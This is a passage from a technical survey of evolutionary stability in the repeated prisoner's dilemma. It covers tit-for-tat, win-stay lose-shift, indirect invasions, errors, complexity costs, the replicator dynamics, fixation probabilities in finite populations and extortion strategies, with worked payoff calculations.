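| Tit-for-tat | Alternate, or defect for ever | the larger of (T − R)/(R − S) and (T − R)/(T − P) | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | Defect for ever | (T − R)/(R − P) | 1 | 1/2 |

The last column uses the payoffs from the simulations in *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2018), which set δ at 0.75. All three strategies are equilibria under these conditions. Win-stay, lose-shift fails at every δ below 1 when T is 5, but when T is 4 it is an equilibrium as long as δ is at least 0.5.

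These thresholds apply at the start of a match. They do not show that a player would want to carry out the threat once the other has defected. Norman (2018), in *Inefficient Stage Nash is not Stable*, notes that tit-for-tat fails this stricter test, called subgame perfection. After a single defection, a tit-for-tat player who retaliates against another tit-for-tat player starts a cycle worth 5/(1 − δ²), while one who lets the defection pass gets 3/(1 − δ). The threat deters defection only if δ is at least 2/3, but for any δ above 2/3 the player does better to forgive than to retaliate.

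### The folk theorem

The same kind of threat supports far more than steady cooperation. Suppose both players follow any repeating cycle of outcomes that gives each an average of at least P, and each defects for ever if the other departs from it. If δ is high enough, neither player gains by departing. This is the idea behind the folk theorem, and it means that cycles that favour one player can be equilibria too.

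For example, suppose two players repeat a three-round cycle: both cooperate for two rounds, and in the third the first player defects while the second cooperates. The first averages about 3.67 a round and the second 2. The second player is most tempted to defect in the second round of the cycle, just before being exploited. Defecting there earns 5 immediately and 1 in every later round, so continuing the cycle is better when δ exceeds about 0.74. At δ = 0.9, this cycle is therefore an equilibrium, as are full cooperation and permanent defection.

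Biologists and economists hoped that evolutionary stability would narrow the range of equilibria.

### Why tit-for-tat is not evolutionarily stable

In *The evolution of cooperation* (1981), Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton used the ESS concept and the computer tournaments to conclude that reciprocity can get started in an uncooperative world and resist invasion once established. As Norman reports, they also showed that ALLD is not an ESS when payoffs are long-run averages. Tit-for-tat and ALLD both average 1 a round against ALLD, but tit-for-tat averages 3 against itself, so ALLD fails the second condition. With discounting, tit-for-tat's small loss in the first round breaks the tie, and ALLD can resist a small number of tit-for-tat players.

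Tit-for-tat resists ALLD when δ is high enough, but it cannot keep out ALLC. At δ = 0.9, all four pairings of tit-for-tat and ALLC give each player a payoff of 30, so tit-for-tat fails both stability conditions and ALLC's share of the population can grow by chance.

Suppose ALLC reaches a share x of a population that otherwise plays tit-for-tat. A rare defector earns 50 from each ALLC player and 14 from each tit-for-tat player, while everyone else earns 30, so the defector does better once x passes 4/9. The general threshold at these payoffs is 1 − 1/(2δ), which rises towards one half as δ approaches 1. Longer relationships make the invasion harder, but a defector can still invade whenever ALLC makes up at least half the population.

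In a more realistic population, where a few defectors are always present, the tie between tit-for-tat and ALLC disappears. Tit-for-tat earns 9 against each defector and ALLC earns 0, so selection holds ALLC down. But other rare strategies can give a mutant an advantage over tit-for-tat in the same way. Tit-for-two-tats, which defects only after two defections in a row, ties with tit-for-tat when they play each other. They score differently against suspicious tit-for-tat, which opens with defection and then copies. At δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat falls into alternating retaliation against it and earns about 23.7, while tit-for-two-tats overlooks the first defection and earns 27. Tit-for-two-tats therefore outscores tit-for-tat wherever a few suspicious players are present.

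The problem extends to every pure (deterministic) strategy. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987), in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*, concluded that this "casts doubt on several of Axelrod's conclusions". For any pure strategy s, there are histories that two copies of s never produce. A mutant t can play exactly like s except after one of those histories. A third strategy can then bring that history about, reward t's response and punish s's response. If δ is high enough, t outscores s whenever the third strategy is present. Norman reports that Farrell and Ware extended the result to finite mixtures of pure strategies in 1989, and that Kim extended it to all strategies in 1994.

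Much of the apparent contradiction comes from different definitions of "stable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Stability Concepts in Evolutionary Games* compares four of them. In the table, t stands for any mutant and k for any third strategy.

| Source of the condition | Requirement when t does worse than s against s | Requirement when t ties with s against s |
|---|---|---|
| Axelrod, "collective stability" | None | None |
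| Bendor and Swistak | None | V(s, t) ≥ V(t, t) |
| Maynard Smith | None | V(s, t) > V(t, t) |
| Boyd and Lorberbaum | None | V(s, k) ≥ V(t, k) for every k |

Axelrod's condition is the Nash condition, which tit-for-tat meets when δ is at least 2/3. Jonathan Bendor and Piotr Swistak's condition is neutral stability. Tit-for-tat meets this too above that threshold, because any mutant that ties with it must cooperate with everyone who cooperates with the mutant. The mutant therefore also earns 3 a round against itself and cannot do better than tit-for-tat. In 1995 Bendor and Swistak used this distinction to reconcile the two sides. No strategy is sure to eliminate every invader, but many can stop any single invader from spreading, and their behavior ranges from full cooperation to full defection.

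That leaves Axelrod with a much weaker claim, since ALLD is neutrally stable too. *The Evolutionary Stability of Cooperation* (Bendor and Swistak, 1997) recovers part of his conclusion by asking how large a share of the population a strategy needs to withstand invaders. Strategies that cooperate conditionally and retaliate need the smallest share, and purely defecting strategies need the largest. For example, at δ = 0.9, tit-for-tat withstands any mixture of ALLC and ALLD if it holds more than 5/9 of the population. ALLD must hold more than 16/17, because tit-for-tat players with more than 1/17 of the population would earn enough from one another to outscore it. At δ = 0.99, ALLD needs more than 99%.

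### Leaving an equilibrium in neutral steps

Neutral stability rules out a mutant that has a direct advantage, but a neutral mutant can still spread by drift and allow another mutant to invade. Matthijs van Veelen and Julián García call this sequence an *indirect invasion*. For example, ALLC can drift into a population playing tit-for-tat, after which ALLD can invade. Similar sequences lead away from defection.

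*No Strategy Can Win* describes how a neutral mutant can make it possible to invade a population of ALLD players. The mutant is suspicious tit-for-tat, which defects first and then copies the other player, so it always defects against ALLD. A strategy that cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies the other player cannot invade ALLD directly, because at δ = 0.9 it earns 8.1 against ALLD, while ALLD players earn 10 from each other. But against suspicious tit-for-tat it loses only the first round, and both cooperate from then on, so it earns 27. At these payoffs it can invade once suspicious tit-for-tat makes up slightly more than a tenth of the population.

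García and van Veelen (2016), in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proved that such a path leads out of every equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma if the chance of another round is large enough. A strategy is *robust against indirect invasions* if no such path leads out of it. This requirement is weaker than the ESS conditions and stronger than neutral stability, but no strategy, however complicated, meets it when another round is that likely.

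Each of these definitions predicts how a population will behave under the replicator dynamics, in which strategies that earn more than average become more common. After a small disturbance, a population at an ESS returns to it, while a population at a neutrally stable strategy stays nearby but need not return. If the strategy is robust against indirect invasions, the population may move among equivalent strategies, but selection brings it back to that group. In a finite population, random drift causes this movement, and how often it leads to a new equilibrium depends on population size and on which mutants appear.

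Grouping tit-for-tat with its look-alikes does not solve the problem, even if drift within the group no longer counts as instability, because the group would have to include ALLC, which is not a best reply to itself.

### Errors

Strategies that look like the one being tested can survive alongside it because they differ from it only in situations that never arise. If players sometimes make mistakes, every situation arises eventually, and most ties in payoff disappear. Robert Sugden in 1986 and Robert Boyd in 1989 showed that evolutionarily stable strategies exist when players occasionally make mistakes.

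Errors break the tie between tit-for-tat and an ALLC mutant in the mutant's favour. With 1% errors and long-run average payoffs, two tit-for-tat players average only 2.25 each, because one mistaken defection sets off a run of retaliation. An ALLC player among them averages about 2.96, because it keeps trying to cooperate after a defection. Tit-for-tat is therefore no longer even a Nash equilibrium.

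*Are there really no evolutionarily stable strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma?* (2002) restricts every probability of cooperating to lie between a small number e and 1 − e. An evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must then cooperate with probability e or 1 − e after each history. For sufficiently small e, the only three memory-one ESSs are noisy versions of ALLD (always defect), win-stay-lose-shift, and a "grudge" strategy that cooperates only after mutual cooperation.

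Win-stay, lose-shift is not stable at the conventional payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With 1% errors, it averages about 2.95 against itself, while a strategy that intends always to defect averages 2.985 against it. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable only if 2R is greater than T + P, and at these payoffs both equal 6. The grudge strategy resists invasion, but its players almost never recover from a mistake. With 1% errors, two of them cooperate together in about 0.5% of rounds and average 1.04, almost as little as ALLD.

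In 1990, Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin concluded that neutral stability implies full cooperation if payoffs are long-run averages, strategies have finite complexity, and mistakes are so rare that they matter only when payoffs otherwise tie. In Norman's account, the argument takes an inefficient strategy and supposes that mistakes have produced the worst possible history for it. For grim trigger, that history is a defection, after which both players defect forever. A mutant can behave like the natives until then and afterwards try cooperating, as a kind of secret handshake. If the partner is another mutant, the two cooperate from then on. If the partner is a native, the mutant goes back to defecting, and the one bad round does not lower its long-run average payoff. Norman obtained a related result by requiring that an equilibrium survive every possible pattern of small mistakes. With very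 patient players, permanent defection and grim trigger fail this test, but a set of strategies similar to win-stay, lose-shift passes.

The handshake depends on patience. With a discount factor below 1, each failed attempt lowers the mutant's payoff, so a rare mutant that mostly meets members of the existing population can lose more than it gains. Norman's instability result is also weaker with discounting.

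### Costs for complex strategies

Another way to break ties is to penalize complexity, usually measured by the number of states in a machine. ALLD and ALLC have one state each, and tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift have two. Theorists have used this penalty to support nearly opposite conclusions.

Volij supposes that players care first about their long-run average payoff and use the number of states only to break ties. ALLD is then the only ESS. It is stable because no other one-state machine does as well against it. Larger machines fail because any that is an equilibrium against itself has a copy with the same number of states that follows the same path but ignores the opponent's moves. The copy and the original earn the same in every pairing, so the copy can enter the population by drift. Because the copy ignores its opponent, ALLD is a best reply to it and has fewer states.

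Schlag (1993), in *Dynamic Stability in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma Played by Finite Automata*, calls such copies "toothless." Under replicator dynamics with discounting and a cost for each automaton state, he found that a population made up entirely of ALLD players was the only asymptotically stable set containing a pure strategy. Populations near an asymptotically stable set stay close and return to it. He also found that ALLD's protection vanishes as δ approaches 1 and the cost approaches 0. At the conventional payoffs, with δ = 0.9 and a cost of 0.01 a round for each state, grim trigger can take over from ALLD if it starts with about 6.5% of the population. With δ = 0.99 and a cost of 0.001, it needs less than 0.6%.

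Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson concluded in 1992 that only strategies that cooperate in almost every round are stable. They too treated complexity as a tie-breaker, but they applied it later than Volij does. Their test first compares the average payoffs of natives and mutants across the whole population, including the few mutants, and counts states only if those averages are equal. Volij gives an example in which this order matters. One machine has three states and cooperates until the opponent's second defection. The other has two states and defects until the opponent cooperates, then cooperates for ever. Against the three-state machine, both machines earn 3 a round. But two copies of the two-state machine defect against each other for ever, so as mutants they earn less on average than three-state natives, and Binmore and Samuelson's test rejects them without counting states.

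Under Binmore and Samuelson's test, the larger machine resists invasion because even a tiny share of mutants lowers the mutants' average payoff. But in a population with no mutants, a player would gain by switching to the smaller machine. The strategies that pass the test therefore need not be Nash equilibria, a serious drawback for a test meant to choose among equilibria.

In 1996 David Cooper subtracted a small fixed cost per state from a strategy's payoff, instead of using the number of states only to break ties. He found that a neutrally stable strategy could then approximately attain any payoff between mutual defection and mutual cooperation. Cooper attributed the difference from Binmore and Samuelson's result to his positive costs. Volij argues convincingly that it comes from the definition of stability, because under both kinds of cost the ordinary ESS test selects ALLD, while neutral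 stability preserves the folk theorem. *In and out of Equilibrium II* (van Veelen and Garcia, 2012) extended Cooper's result to games with discounting.

Muhammad and Joseph (2026) ask how large the cost of machine states can be before cooperation stops being an equilibrium, in *Equilibrium Thresholds in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with State Costs*. Grim trigger fails at any positive cost, because its punishment state goes unused when both players cooperate, and a player can avoid the cost of that state by switching to ALLC. Cooperation can still be an equilibrium if the punishment states are also needed to reach cooperation. Their "password" machines defect for N rounds, then cooperate for as long as the opponent does, and restart the password after any wrong move. A player who drops the extra states can no longer complete the password.

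With N = 2 and the conventional payoffs, the password machine has three states and earns 3 a round against a copy of itself. ALLD has one state and averages 7/3 against the machine, because it meets defection twice and cooperation once in every three rounds. If each state reduces the payoff by λ a round, the password machine is an equilibrium when 3 − 3λ ≥ 7/3 − λ, which means λ ≤ 1/3. Muhammad and Joseph prove that no other machine supports mutual cooperation at a higher λ. A one-round password fails at these payoffs for any positive λ, because ALLD then alternately earns 5 and 1 and averages 3, as it does against win-stay, lose-shift.

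Once the password is over, a player no longer needs the states that produce it. A player who could change machines in mid-match would therefore switch to ALLC, and the partner would then switch to ALLD. Muhammad and Joseph show that no positive cost allows mutual cooperation if players may make such changes. Copies that don't punish defection can also drift into a population of password machines, so these equilibria are not evolutionarily stable either.

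### When the number of rounds is known

If both players know which round is last, every Nash equilibrium of the repeated game produces mutual defection throughout. However, always defecting (ALLD) is only neutrally stable, not an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS). In a two-round game, for example, a mutant could defect first and then cooperate only if the other player cooperated. This mutant defects in both rounds against ALLD players and other mutants, so it earns the same payoff as ALLD.

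If that mutant drifts above a quarter of the population, a strategy that cooperates first and then defects can invade. Over the two rounds it earns 0 + 5 against the mutant and 0 + 1 against ALLD, while the others earn 2 against each other. But ALLD earns 6 against the newcomer and the mutant earns only 5, so selection soon favours unconditional defection again. If the population settles, it must settle at an equilibrium, and players defect in every equilibrium of this game. Drift can therefore produce occasional bursts of cooperation in the finite game, but no lasting cooperative state.

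Abraham Neyman showed in 1985 that limiting the complexity of strategies can make cooperation an equilibrium outcome in a game of known length. The best plan against tit-for-tat in a hundred-round game is to cooperate 99 times and then defect once. A machine needs a hundred states to count that far when its opponent always cooperates. If no player can use more than ten states, tit-for-tat is an equilibrium, because no machine of that size can time its defections well enough to gain. In experiments on learning agents, a fixed match length therefore matters only if the agents can count the rounds or observe how many remain.

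### Which test to use

The way to test whether a fixed agent can be exploited is to compute the best reply to it at the actual discount factor. A best reply to a memory-one agent need depend only on the last round's outcome, so it is enough to check sixteen deterministic rules, each with either opening move. Testing the agent only against ALLD and a few familiar strategies can miss a better reply. At δ = 0.6, for example, a player who alternates between defecting and cooperating earns more against tit-for-tat than tit-for-tat earns against itself. If the agent can reconsider during a match, the same calculation should start from every state it can reach, including those that follow a defection.

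When rare newcomers to a population copy or inherit their strategies, the two ESS conditions are the right place to start. They give a clear answer when the researcher lists a small set of possible strategies. In the full repeated game, no strategy can be more than neutrally stable, so it is more useful to measure how large an invasion a strategy withstands and to find which mixture of newcomers is most dangerous. When the population is finite and new strategies keep appearing, the researcher should also look for neutral mutants and for invaders that can succeed once those mutants spread.

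If the real players make errors, the model should include errors at the same rate. An error rate that approaches zero can break ties in a theoretical argument, but it can mislead about a system that errs once in a hundred moves. A penalty for complexity should also reflect the real agents. Counting a strategy's states makes sense if using more memory really puts agents at a disadvantage. The order in which a test compares payoffs and complexity can reverse its result, so that order should match how the agents are actually selected.

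## How to find which equilibrium an evolving population reaches

At δ = 0.9, a population of defectors and a population of tit-for-tat players can each resist a few newcomers who use the other strategy. Predicting which of the two a population will reach requires a starting mix of strategies and a rule for how strategies spread. The simplest such rule is the replicator equation, which is deterministic.

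### The replicator equation

If x lists the shares of the strategies in a population and A is the payoff matrix, the share of strategy i changes at the rate

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ[(Ax)ᵢ − xᵀAx].

The first term in the brackets is the strategy's expected payoff against a random member of the population, and the second is the population's average payoff. With only two strategies, the rate for the first is x(1 − x) times its payoff advantage over the second.

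In the one-round game, a share x of cooperators average 3x and defectors average 5x + (1 − x) = 1 + 4x. The cooperators' advantage is therefore −(1 + x), and

dx/dt = −x(1 − x)(1 + x).

The rate is negative whenever x lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the share of cooperators falls toward zero from any mixed start. In the exact solution, x/√(1 − x²) shrinks by a factor of e in each unit of time. A population that starts with 99% cooperators has 50% after about 2.5 units and 1% after about 6.6. Doubling all the payoffs would double the speed, so these times mean little outside the model. A population of only cooperators does not change, but only because the equation cannot introduce a strategy that is absent.

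### Basins of attraction and risk dominance

Now let tit-for-tat meet ALLD in a game with an expected length of n = 1/(1 − δ) rounds. Two tit-for-tat players earn 3n each and two defectors earn n each. When the strategies meet, tit-for-tat earns n − 1 and ALLD earns n + 4. If tit-for-tat has a share x of the population, its advantage over ALLD is

3nx + (n − 1)(1 − x) − (n + 4)x − n(1 − x) = (2n − 3)x − 1.

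In a game of n rounds, with n greater than 2, tit-for-tat spreads when its share of the population exceeds 1/(2n − 3) and dies out when its share is lower. With ten rounds, this threshold is 1/17, or about 5.9%. Starting shares below the threshold are in ALLD's basin of attraction, and those above it are in tit-for-tat's.

| Expected rounds | δ | Share tit-for-tat needs in order to spread |
|---|---|---|
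| 2.25 | 0.56 | 2/3 |
| 2.5 | 0.6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1/5 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 1/17 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1/197 |

The barrier also applies to a single player who is unsure what the other will do. At ten rounds, tit-for-tat is the better choice if the player thinks the other is more than 1/17 likely to use it. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten called a strategy *risk dominant* in a game of this kind if it is the better reply to an opponent who is equally likely to use either strategy. The risk-dominant strategy is also the one with the larger basin, so tit-for-tat is risk dominant when n is greater than 2.5. When n is between 2 and 2.5, mutual tit-for-tat is an equilibrium and gives both players a higher payoff than mutual defection, but ALLD is risk dominant.

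Adding a third strategy changes the basins of attraction. Suppose ALLC joins the ten-round game, and let T, C and D be the shares of tit-for-tat, ALLC and ALLD. The replicator equation again has an exact solution, which shows that defectors die out if 17T > 1 + C and take over if 17T < 1 + C. Unconditional cooperators therefore raise the share of tit-for-tat needed to eliminate defection, because defectors exploit them. For example, if the population starts with 10% tit-for-tat, 60% ALLC and 30% ALLD, the defectors climb to about 93% while ALLC almost disappears. Tit-for-tat then takes the population back, because its share is still just above the 1/17 it needs when ALLC is absent. If the population had started with 9% tit-for-tat and 31% ALLD, defection would have won. An observer who stopped watching the first population near its peak of defection would have predicted the wrong outcome.

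### Finite populations and the one-third rule

In the replicator equation, a lone tit-for-tat player among defectors always dies out. In a finite population, its descendants can by chance become common enough for selection to favor them. In *Emergence of cooperation and evolutionary stability in finite populations* (2004), Nowak, Sasaki and colleagues used a model called the *Moran process* to calculate how often this happens.

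The population has a fixed size N. Each player's fitness is 1 − w + w × (average payoff against the others), where w, between 0 and 1, is the intensity of selection. At each step, one player reproduces, chosen with probability proportional to fitness. The offspring copies its parent's strategy and replaces a player chosen at random. Without mutation, one strategy eventually takes over the whole population. The *fixation probability*, ρ, is the chance that a single mutant's strategy takes over. A mutant with no advantage or disadvantage has ρ = 1/N, since every player's line is equally likely to survive. Selection favours the mutant's strategy replacing the existing one if ρ is greater than 1/N.

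Consider ten players, ten rounds and w = 0.01. A lone tit-for-tat player earns 9 and the defectors average 10.44, because one of their nine opponents is exploitable. The corresponding fitnesses are 1.08 and 1.094. The number of tit-for-tat players rises to two with probability 0.0889 and falls to zero with probability 0.0901, and otherwise it stays the same. With two tit-for-tat players, each earns 11.33 and the defectors average 10.89, so the advantage has already changed sides. The whole path enters the formula

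ρ = 1/(1 + Σₖ Πᵢ gᵢ/fᵢ),

where k runs from 1 to N − 1, i runs from 1 to k, and fᵢ and gᵢ are the fitnesses of tit-for-tat and ALLD when there are i tit-for-tat players.

| Population size | Fixation probability of one tit-for-tat player | Neutral mutant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.114 | 0.1 |
| 100 | about 0.025 | 0.01 |
| 100,000 | about 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻⁵ |

Tit-for-tat therefore takes over most easily in populations of intermediate size. In a very small population, helping an opponent hurts a player because the opponent is a large share of the player's competitors. In a very large one, tit-for-tat would have to spread by chance to thousands of players, against selection, before selection began to favor it.

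The exact condition for ρ > 1/N is complicated, but it simplifies when selection is weak. Each ratio gᵢ/fᵢ is then close to 1, and the sum in the formula depends on the payoff gaps between the strategies. The gap with i mutants appears in N − i of the products, so gaps count most when mutants are rare. With these weights, the average share of mutants in a large population is one third. The gap is linear in that share, so its value at one third determines whether ρ > 1/N. This is the *one-third rule*: if both strategies are best replies to themselves, weak selection in a large population favours the mutant replacing the resident when the mutant's barrier is below 1/3.

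For tit-for-tat against ALLD in a game of n rounds, the barrier is 1/(2n − 3), so the one-third rule requires more than three rounds. Nowak and colleagues calculate that, at the same payoffs, a population of three needs more than 10.5 rounds and a population of four needs more than 6.75. At ten rounds, weak selection favours tit-for-tat in any population of four or more.

Such results led them to redefine evolutionary stability for a population of size N. Under their definition, a resident strategy is stable if a single mutant has lower fitness than the residents and a fixation probability below 1/N. In the ten-player example, ALLD meets the first condition but not the second, although it is evolutionarily stable against tit-for-tat in the classical sense. In *Evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues counted eight possible patterns of selection between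 two strategies in a finite population, compared with three in an infinite one. The same payoff matrix can produce several of the eight patterns as N changes.

The one-third rule assumes weak selection, meaning that w is small for the given N, so it doesn't apply to the last row of the table. At any fixed w above zero, the fixation probability of a mutant that does worse than residents when rare falls to zero as the population grows.

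### Selection by rare mutation

If mutations keep arriving, a population can eventually leave any equilibrium, even after fixation, so it is more useful to ask how much time it spends at each. Dean Foster and Peyton Young introduced this approach in 1990. In 1993, Young developed a version with random mutation, and Michihiro Kandori, George Mailath and Rafael Rob separately developed another. An equilibrium is *stochastically stable* if the share of time the population spends there stays above zero in the limit as mutation or noise shrinks to zero.

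The method compares how many mutations it takes to move the population from each equilibrium to the other. Suppose 100 players repeatedly switch to whichever of tit-for-tat and ALLD pays more against the other 99, and in each period each player has a small probability ε of mutating, which means picking a strategy at random. With ten rounds, six simultaneous mutants are enough to turn a population of defectors towards tit-for-tat, but the reverse change takes 94. The first change therefore has a probability of order ε⁶ and the second of order ε⁹⁴. As ε shrinks, the second becomes negligible compared with the first, and the population spends nearly all its time at tit-for-tat. In games with two strategies, the method selects the risk-dominant one.

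However, the prediction may take a very long time to come true. Six or more of the 100 players mutate together about once in 1,900 periods when ε = 0.01, and about once in a billion periods when ε = 0.001. A smaller ε makes the prediction sharper but the wait longer, so a population observed for a realistic time may still be where it started.

Foster and Young worked instead with a replicator equation that includes random shocks. Schaefer (2023), in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, explains their model with a potential function, a landscape in which the population rolls downhill. The two equilibria are valleys, and the barrier is the ridge between them. In the ten-round example, the drop from the ridge is about 0.00056 on the ALLD side and 1.25 on the tit-for-tat side. The tit-for-tat valley is 16 times as wide as the ALLD valley but more than 2,200 times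 as deep. If the shocks are equally strong everywhere, then as they weaken, the population spends almost all its time in the tit-for-tat valley.

With more than two strategies, researchers usually assume that mutations are so rare that each one either dies out or takes over before the next appears. The population then moves between states in which everyone plays the same strategy. *α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019), which presents a method for ranking agents such as versions of the Go program AlphaGo, models these moves as a Markov chain. The chance of moving from one state to another depends on the mutant's fixation probability, the probability that it takes over. The chain's stationary distribution gives the share of time the population spends at each strategy.

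Take ALLD, tit-for-tat and ALLC with the conventional payoffs, ten rounds, no errors, N = 100 and w = 0.01. The fixation probabilities are as follows, where the mutant is the strategy that arrives:

| Resident | Mutant | Fixation probability |
|---|---|---|
| ALLD | Tit-for-tat | 0.025 |
| Tit-for-tat | ALLC | 0.01 (neutral) |
| ALLC | ALLD | 0.134 |
| ALLC | Tit-for-tat | 0.01 (neutral) |
| Tit-for-tat | ALLD | 0.00005 |
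| ALLD | ALLC | close to 0 |

The population mostly cycles from ALLD to tit-for-tat to ALLC and back to ALLD. It spends about 69% of its time at tit-for-tat, 26% at ALLD and 5% at ALLC. It stays longest at tit-for-tat because ALLC has no advantage over tit-for-tat and can replace it only by drift, which is slow.

Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, found this cycle in finite populations in which ALLD was the only strict Nash equilibrium, meaning the only one where a player who switches strategy always does worse. Averaged over time, the population could still consist entirely of tit-for-tat players. Toupo, Rand and Strogatz (2015) found cycles without the chance effects of a finite population. They added mutation to the replicator equation for the same three strategies and lowered tit-for-tat's payoff to reflect its complexity. For some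 mutation rates and payoff reductions, the shares of the strategies oscillated indefinitely.

The result depends heavily on population size. With 100,000 players and the same w, the step from ALLD to tit-for-tat has a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵, while ALLC still drifts into tit-for-tat with probability 10⁻⁵, so the population would spend almost all its time defecting. The set of strategies also matters. Schaefer reports that Volij found in 2002 that permanent mutual defection is the only stochastically stable outcome when all finite automata are allowed. The same method selects tit-for-tat when ALLD is its only rival.

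### Simulations with errors and more strategies

Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund carried out the best-known simulations of this kind in the early 1990s. Their 1992 model followed the population shares of many reactive strategies with some randomness in their moves. According to Wolfe and Plotkin's summary, populations usually evolved towards ALLD, but occasionally tit-for-tat opened the way for generous tit-for-tat, which then resisted defectors.

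The payoffs explain that sequence. At first, most strategies in a random mixture cooperate too readily after a defection, and defectors spread by exploiting them. As the exploitable strategies disappear, defectors increasingly meet each other and earn about 1 a round. A small group with strategies close to tit-for-tat now earns more, because its members cooperate with one another and lose little to defectors. Once the defectors are gone, more forgiving players do better than tit-for-tat, because it cannot recover from mistakes.

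Generous tit-for-tat stops deterring defection if the probability g that it forgives a defection is too high. At the conventional payoffs, a player who defects once against it and then returns to cooperation gains 2 immediately and loses 3 in the next round if the other retaliates. The expected loss is 3(1 − g), which exceeds the gain only if g is below 1/3. A player who always defects averages 1 + 4g per round, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation only if g is below 1/2. The upper limit on g for deterring both kinds of defection is therefore 1/3 when future payoffs count as much as present ones.

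Sigmund warned in Discover magazine against assuming that generous cooperation is "the usual thing". Wolfe and Plotkin report that when Lorens Imhof and Nowak later added mutation to the same space of reactive strategies, populations cycled between cooperative and uncooperative phases instead of staying at generous tit-for-tat.

In their next simulations, Nowak and Sigmund (1993) let players respond to their own last move as well as the other player's. Win-stay, lose-shift, which they called Pavlov, was unexpectedly successful. It corrects mistakes, and after an accidental defection it keeps defecting against ALLC, so ALLC cannot spread by drift as it does in a tit-for-tat population. But it cooperates with a permanent defector every second round.

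Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2007), in *Tit-for-tat or win-stay, lose-shift?*, proved what happens when ALLD, ALLC, tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift compete in a Moran process. Their results apply to infinitely repeated games with small error rates, as mutation becomes rare and the population becomes large. In the donation game, with benefit b and cost c, the outcome depends on which strategies are present:

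| Strategies present | Strategy selected |
|---|---|
| ALLD, tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| ALLD, tit-for-tat, ALLC | ALLD |
| ALLD, win-stay lose-shift, with or without ALLC | Win-stay, lose-shift if b/c > 3 and selection is weak enough; ALLD if b/c < 3 |
| All four | Win-stay, lose-shift if b/c > 2; ALLD if b/c < 2 |

The thresholds of 3 and 2 follow from the payoffs. Without errors, win-stay, lose-shift averages b − c against itself and −c/2 against ALLD, while ALLD averages b/2 against win-stay, lose-shift and 0 against itself. Win-stay, lose-shift is therefore a best reply to itself if b − c > b/2, which means b/c > 2, and it is risk dominant if b/c > 3. With tit-for-tat present, only the weaker condition, b/c > 2, matters. A rare tit-for-tat player loses very little to defectors, on the order of the error rate, so the population can easily leave ALLD through tit-for-tat. Other strategies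 then replace it, and Imhof and colleagues describe it as a catalyst that evolution never selects.

They also calculated the share of time a population of 10,000 spends at each strategy, with c = 1 and a baseline fitness of 10, first with the four strategies and then with a generous tit-for-tat that forgives a third of defections.

| b/c | Four strategies: ALLD | Four strategies: WSLS | With GTFT: ALLD | With GTFT: GTFT | With GTFT: WSLS |
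|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 97.4% | 0.8% | 94.8% | 3.8% | 0.5% |
| 2 | 92.0% | 6.1% | 45.7% | 48.8% | 5.0% |
| 2.5 | 3.4% | 96.5% | 2.0% | 5.1% | 92.9% |
| 3 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

A less forgiving version of generous tit-for-tat, with g = 1/10, prevails 63% of the time even at b/c = 1.5. Generous tit-for-tat therefore matters most where the benefit-to-cost ratio is too low to sustain win-stay, lose-shift.

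For general payoffs, win-stay, lose-shift wins among the four strategies only if 2R > T + P, the same condition that decides its stability under errors. It therefore wins at T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. At the conventional payoffs errors favour ALLD, but a variant of win-stay, lose-shift that cooperates after mutual defection with probability x slightly below 1, instead of always, can resist it. Without errors, ALLD averages 1 + 4x/(1 + x) against this variant, which is less than the 3 from mutual cooperation for any x less than 1. At x = 0.9 it averages about 2.89. A simulation restricted to deterministic strategies would exclude this variant.

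Population size, selection intensity, mutation rate and the benefit-to-cost ratio all affect such simulations, as *Mutation enhances cooperation in direct reciprocity* (2023) points out. The pattern of mutation matters too. Most models assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any other strategy. In *The Structure of Mutations and the Evolution of Cooperation*, García and Traulsen (2012) tried reasonable alternatives in which some strategies are harder to reach than others, and found less cooperation. The differences in success between mutants can be small. *Comparing reactive and memory-one strategies of direct reciprocity* reports that, with 100 players and errors, a lone tit-for-tat player takes over ALLD with probability 0.013, only slightly above the 0.01 for a neutral mutant.

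Which strategy wins a simulation depends on the strategies and mutations that the modeller allowed. Researchers can reduce this dependence by choosing the strategies according to a rule. *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* recommends an unbiased set of computationally equivalent strategies, so that a strategy does not win merely because those that could beat it need one more state of memory and were left out.

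### The fate of extortion

An extortionate strategy never scores less than its opponent, but it can still fail to spread. Its spread depends on how its average payoff, including what its copies earn from one another, compares with those of the other strategies in the population. The table shows long-run averages, at the conventional payoffs and without errors, for the extortioner that takes three times its opponent's surplus.

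| Strategy | Its average against the extortioner | The extortioner's average against it | Its average against itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ALLD | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 2.36 | 3 |
| ALLC | 1.91 | 3.73 | 3 |

Of these, extortioners can invade only the population of unconditional cooperators, from whom they earn 3.73, more than the 3 that cooperators earn from one another. They cannot take over, because as they become common they meet each other more often and earn 1 from those meetings, while a cooperator still earns 1.91 from an extortioner. In the replicator equation, the population settles at four ninths extortioners and five ninths cooperators, with both strategies earning about 2.52 on average.

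A population of extortioners also cannot keep out newcomers. No opponent can average less than 1 against an extortioner, because the extortioner would then earn even less, and the two payoffs in any round add up to at least 2. Every mutant therefore earns at least as much against the residents as they earn against each other, which is 1. Tit-for-tat ties with the extortioners and earns 3 against itself, so it spreads from any starting share.

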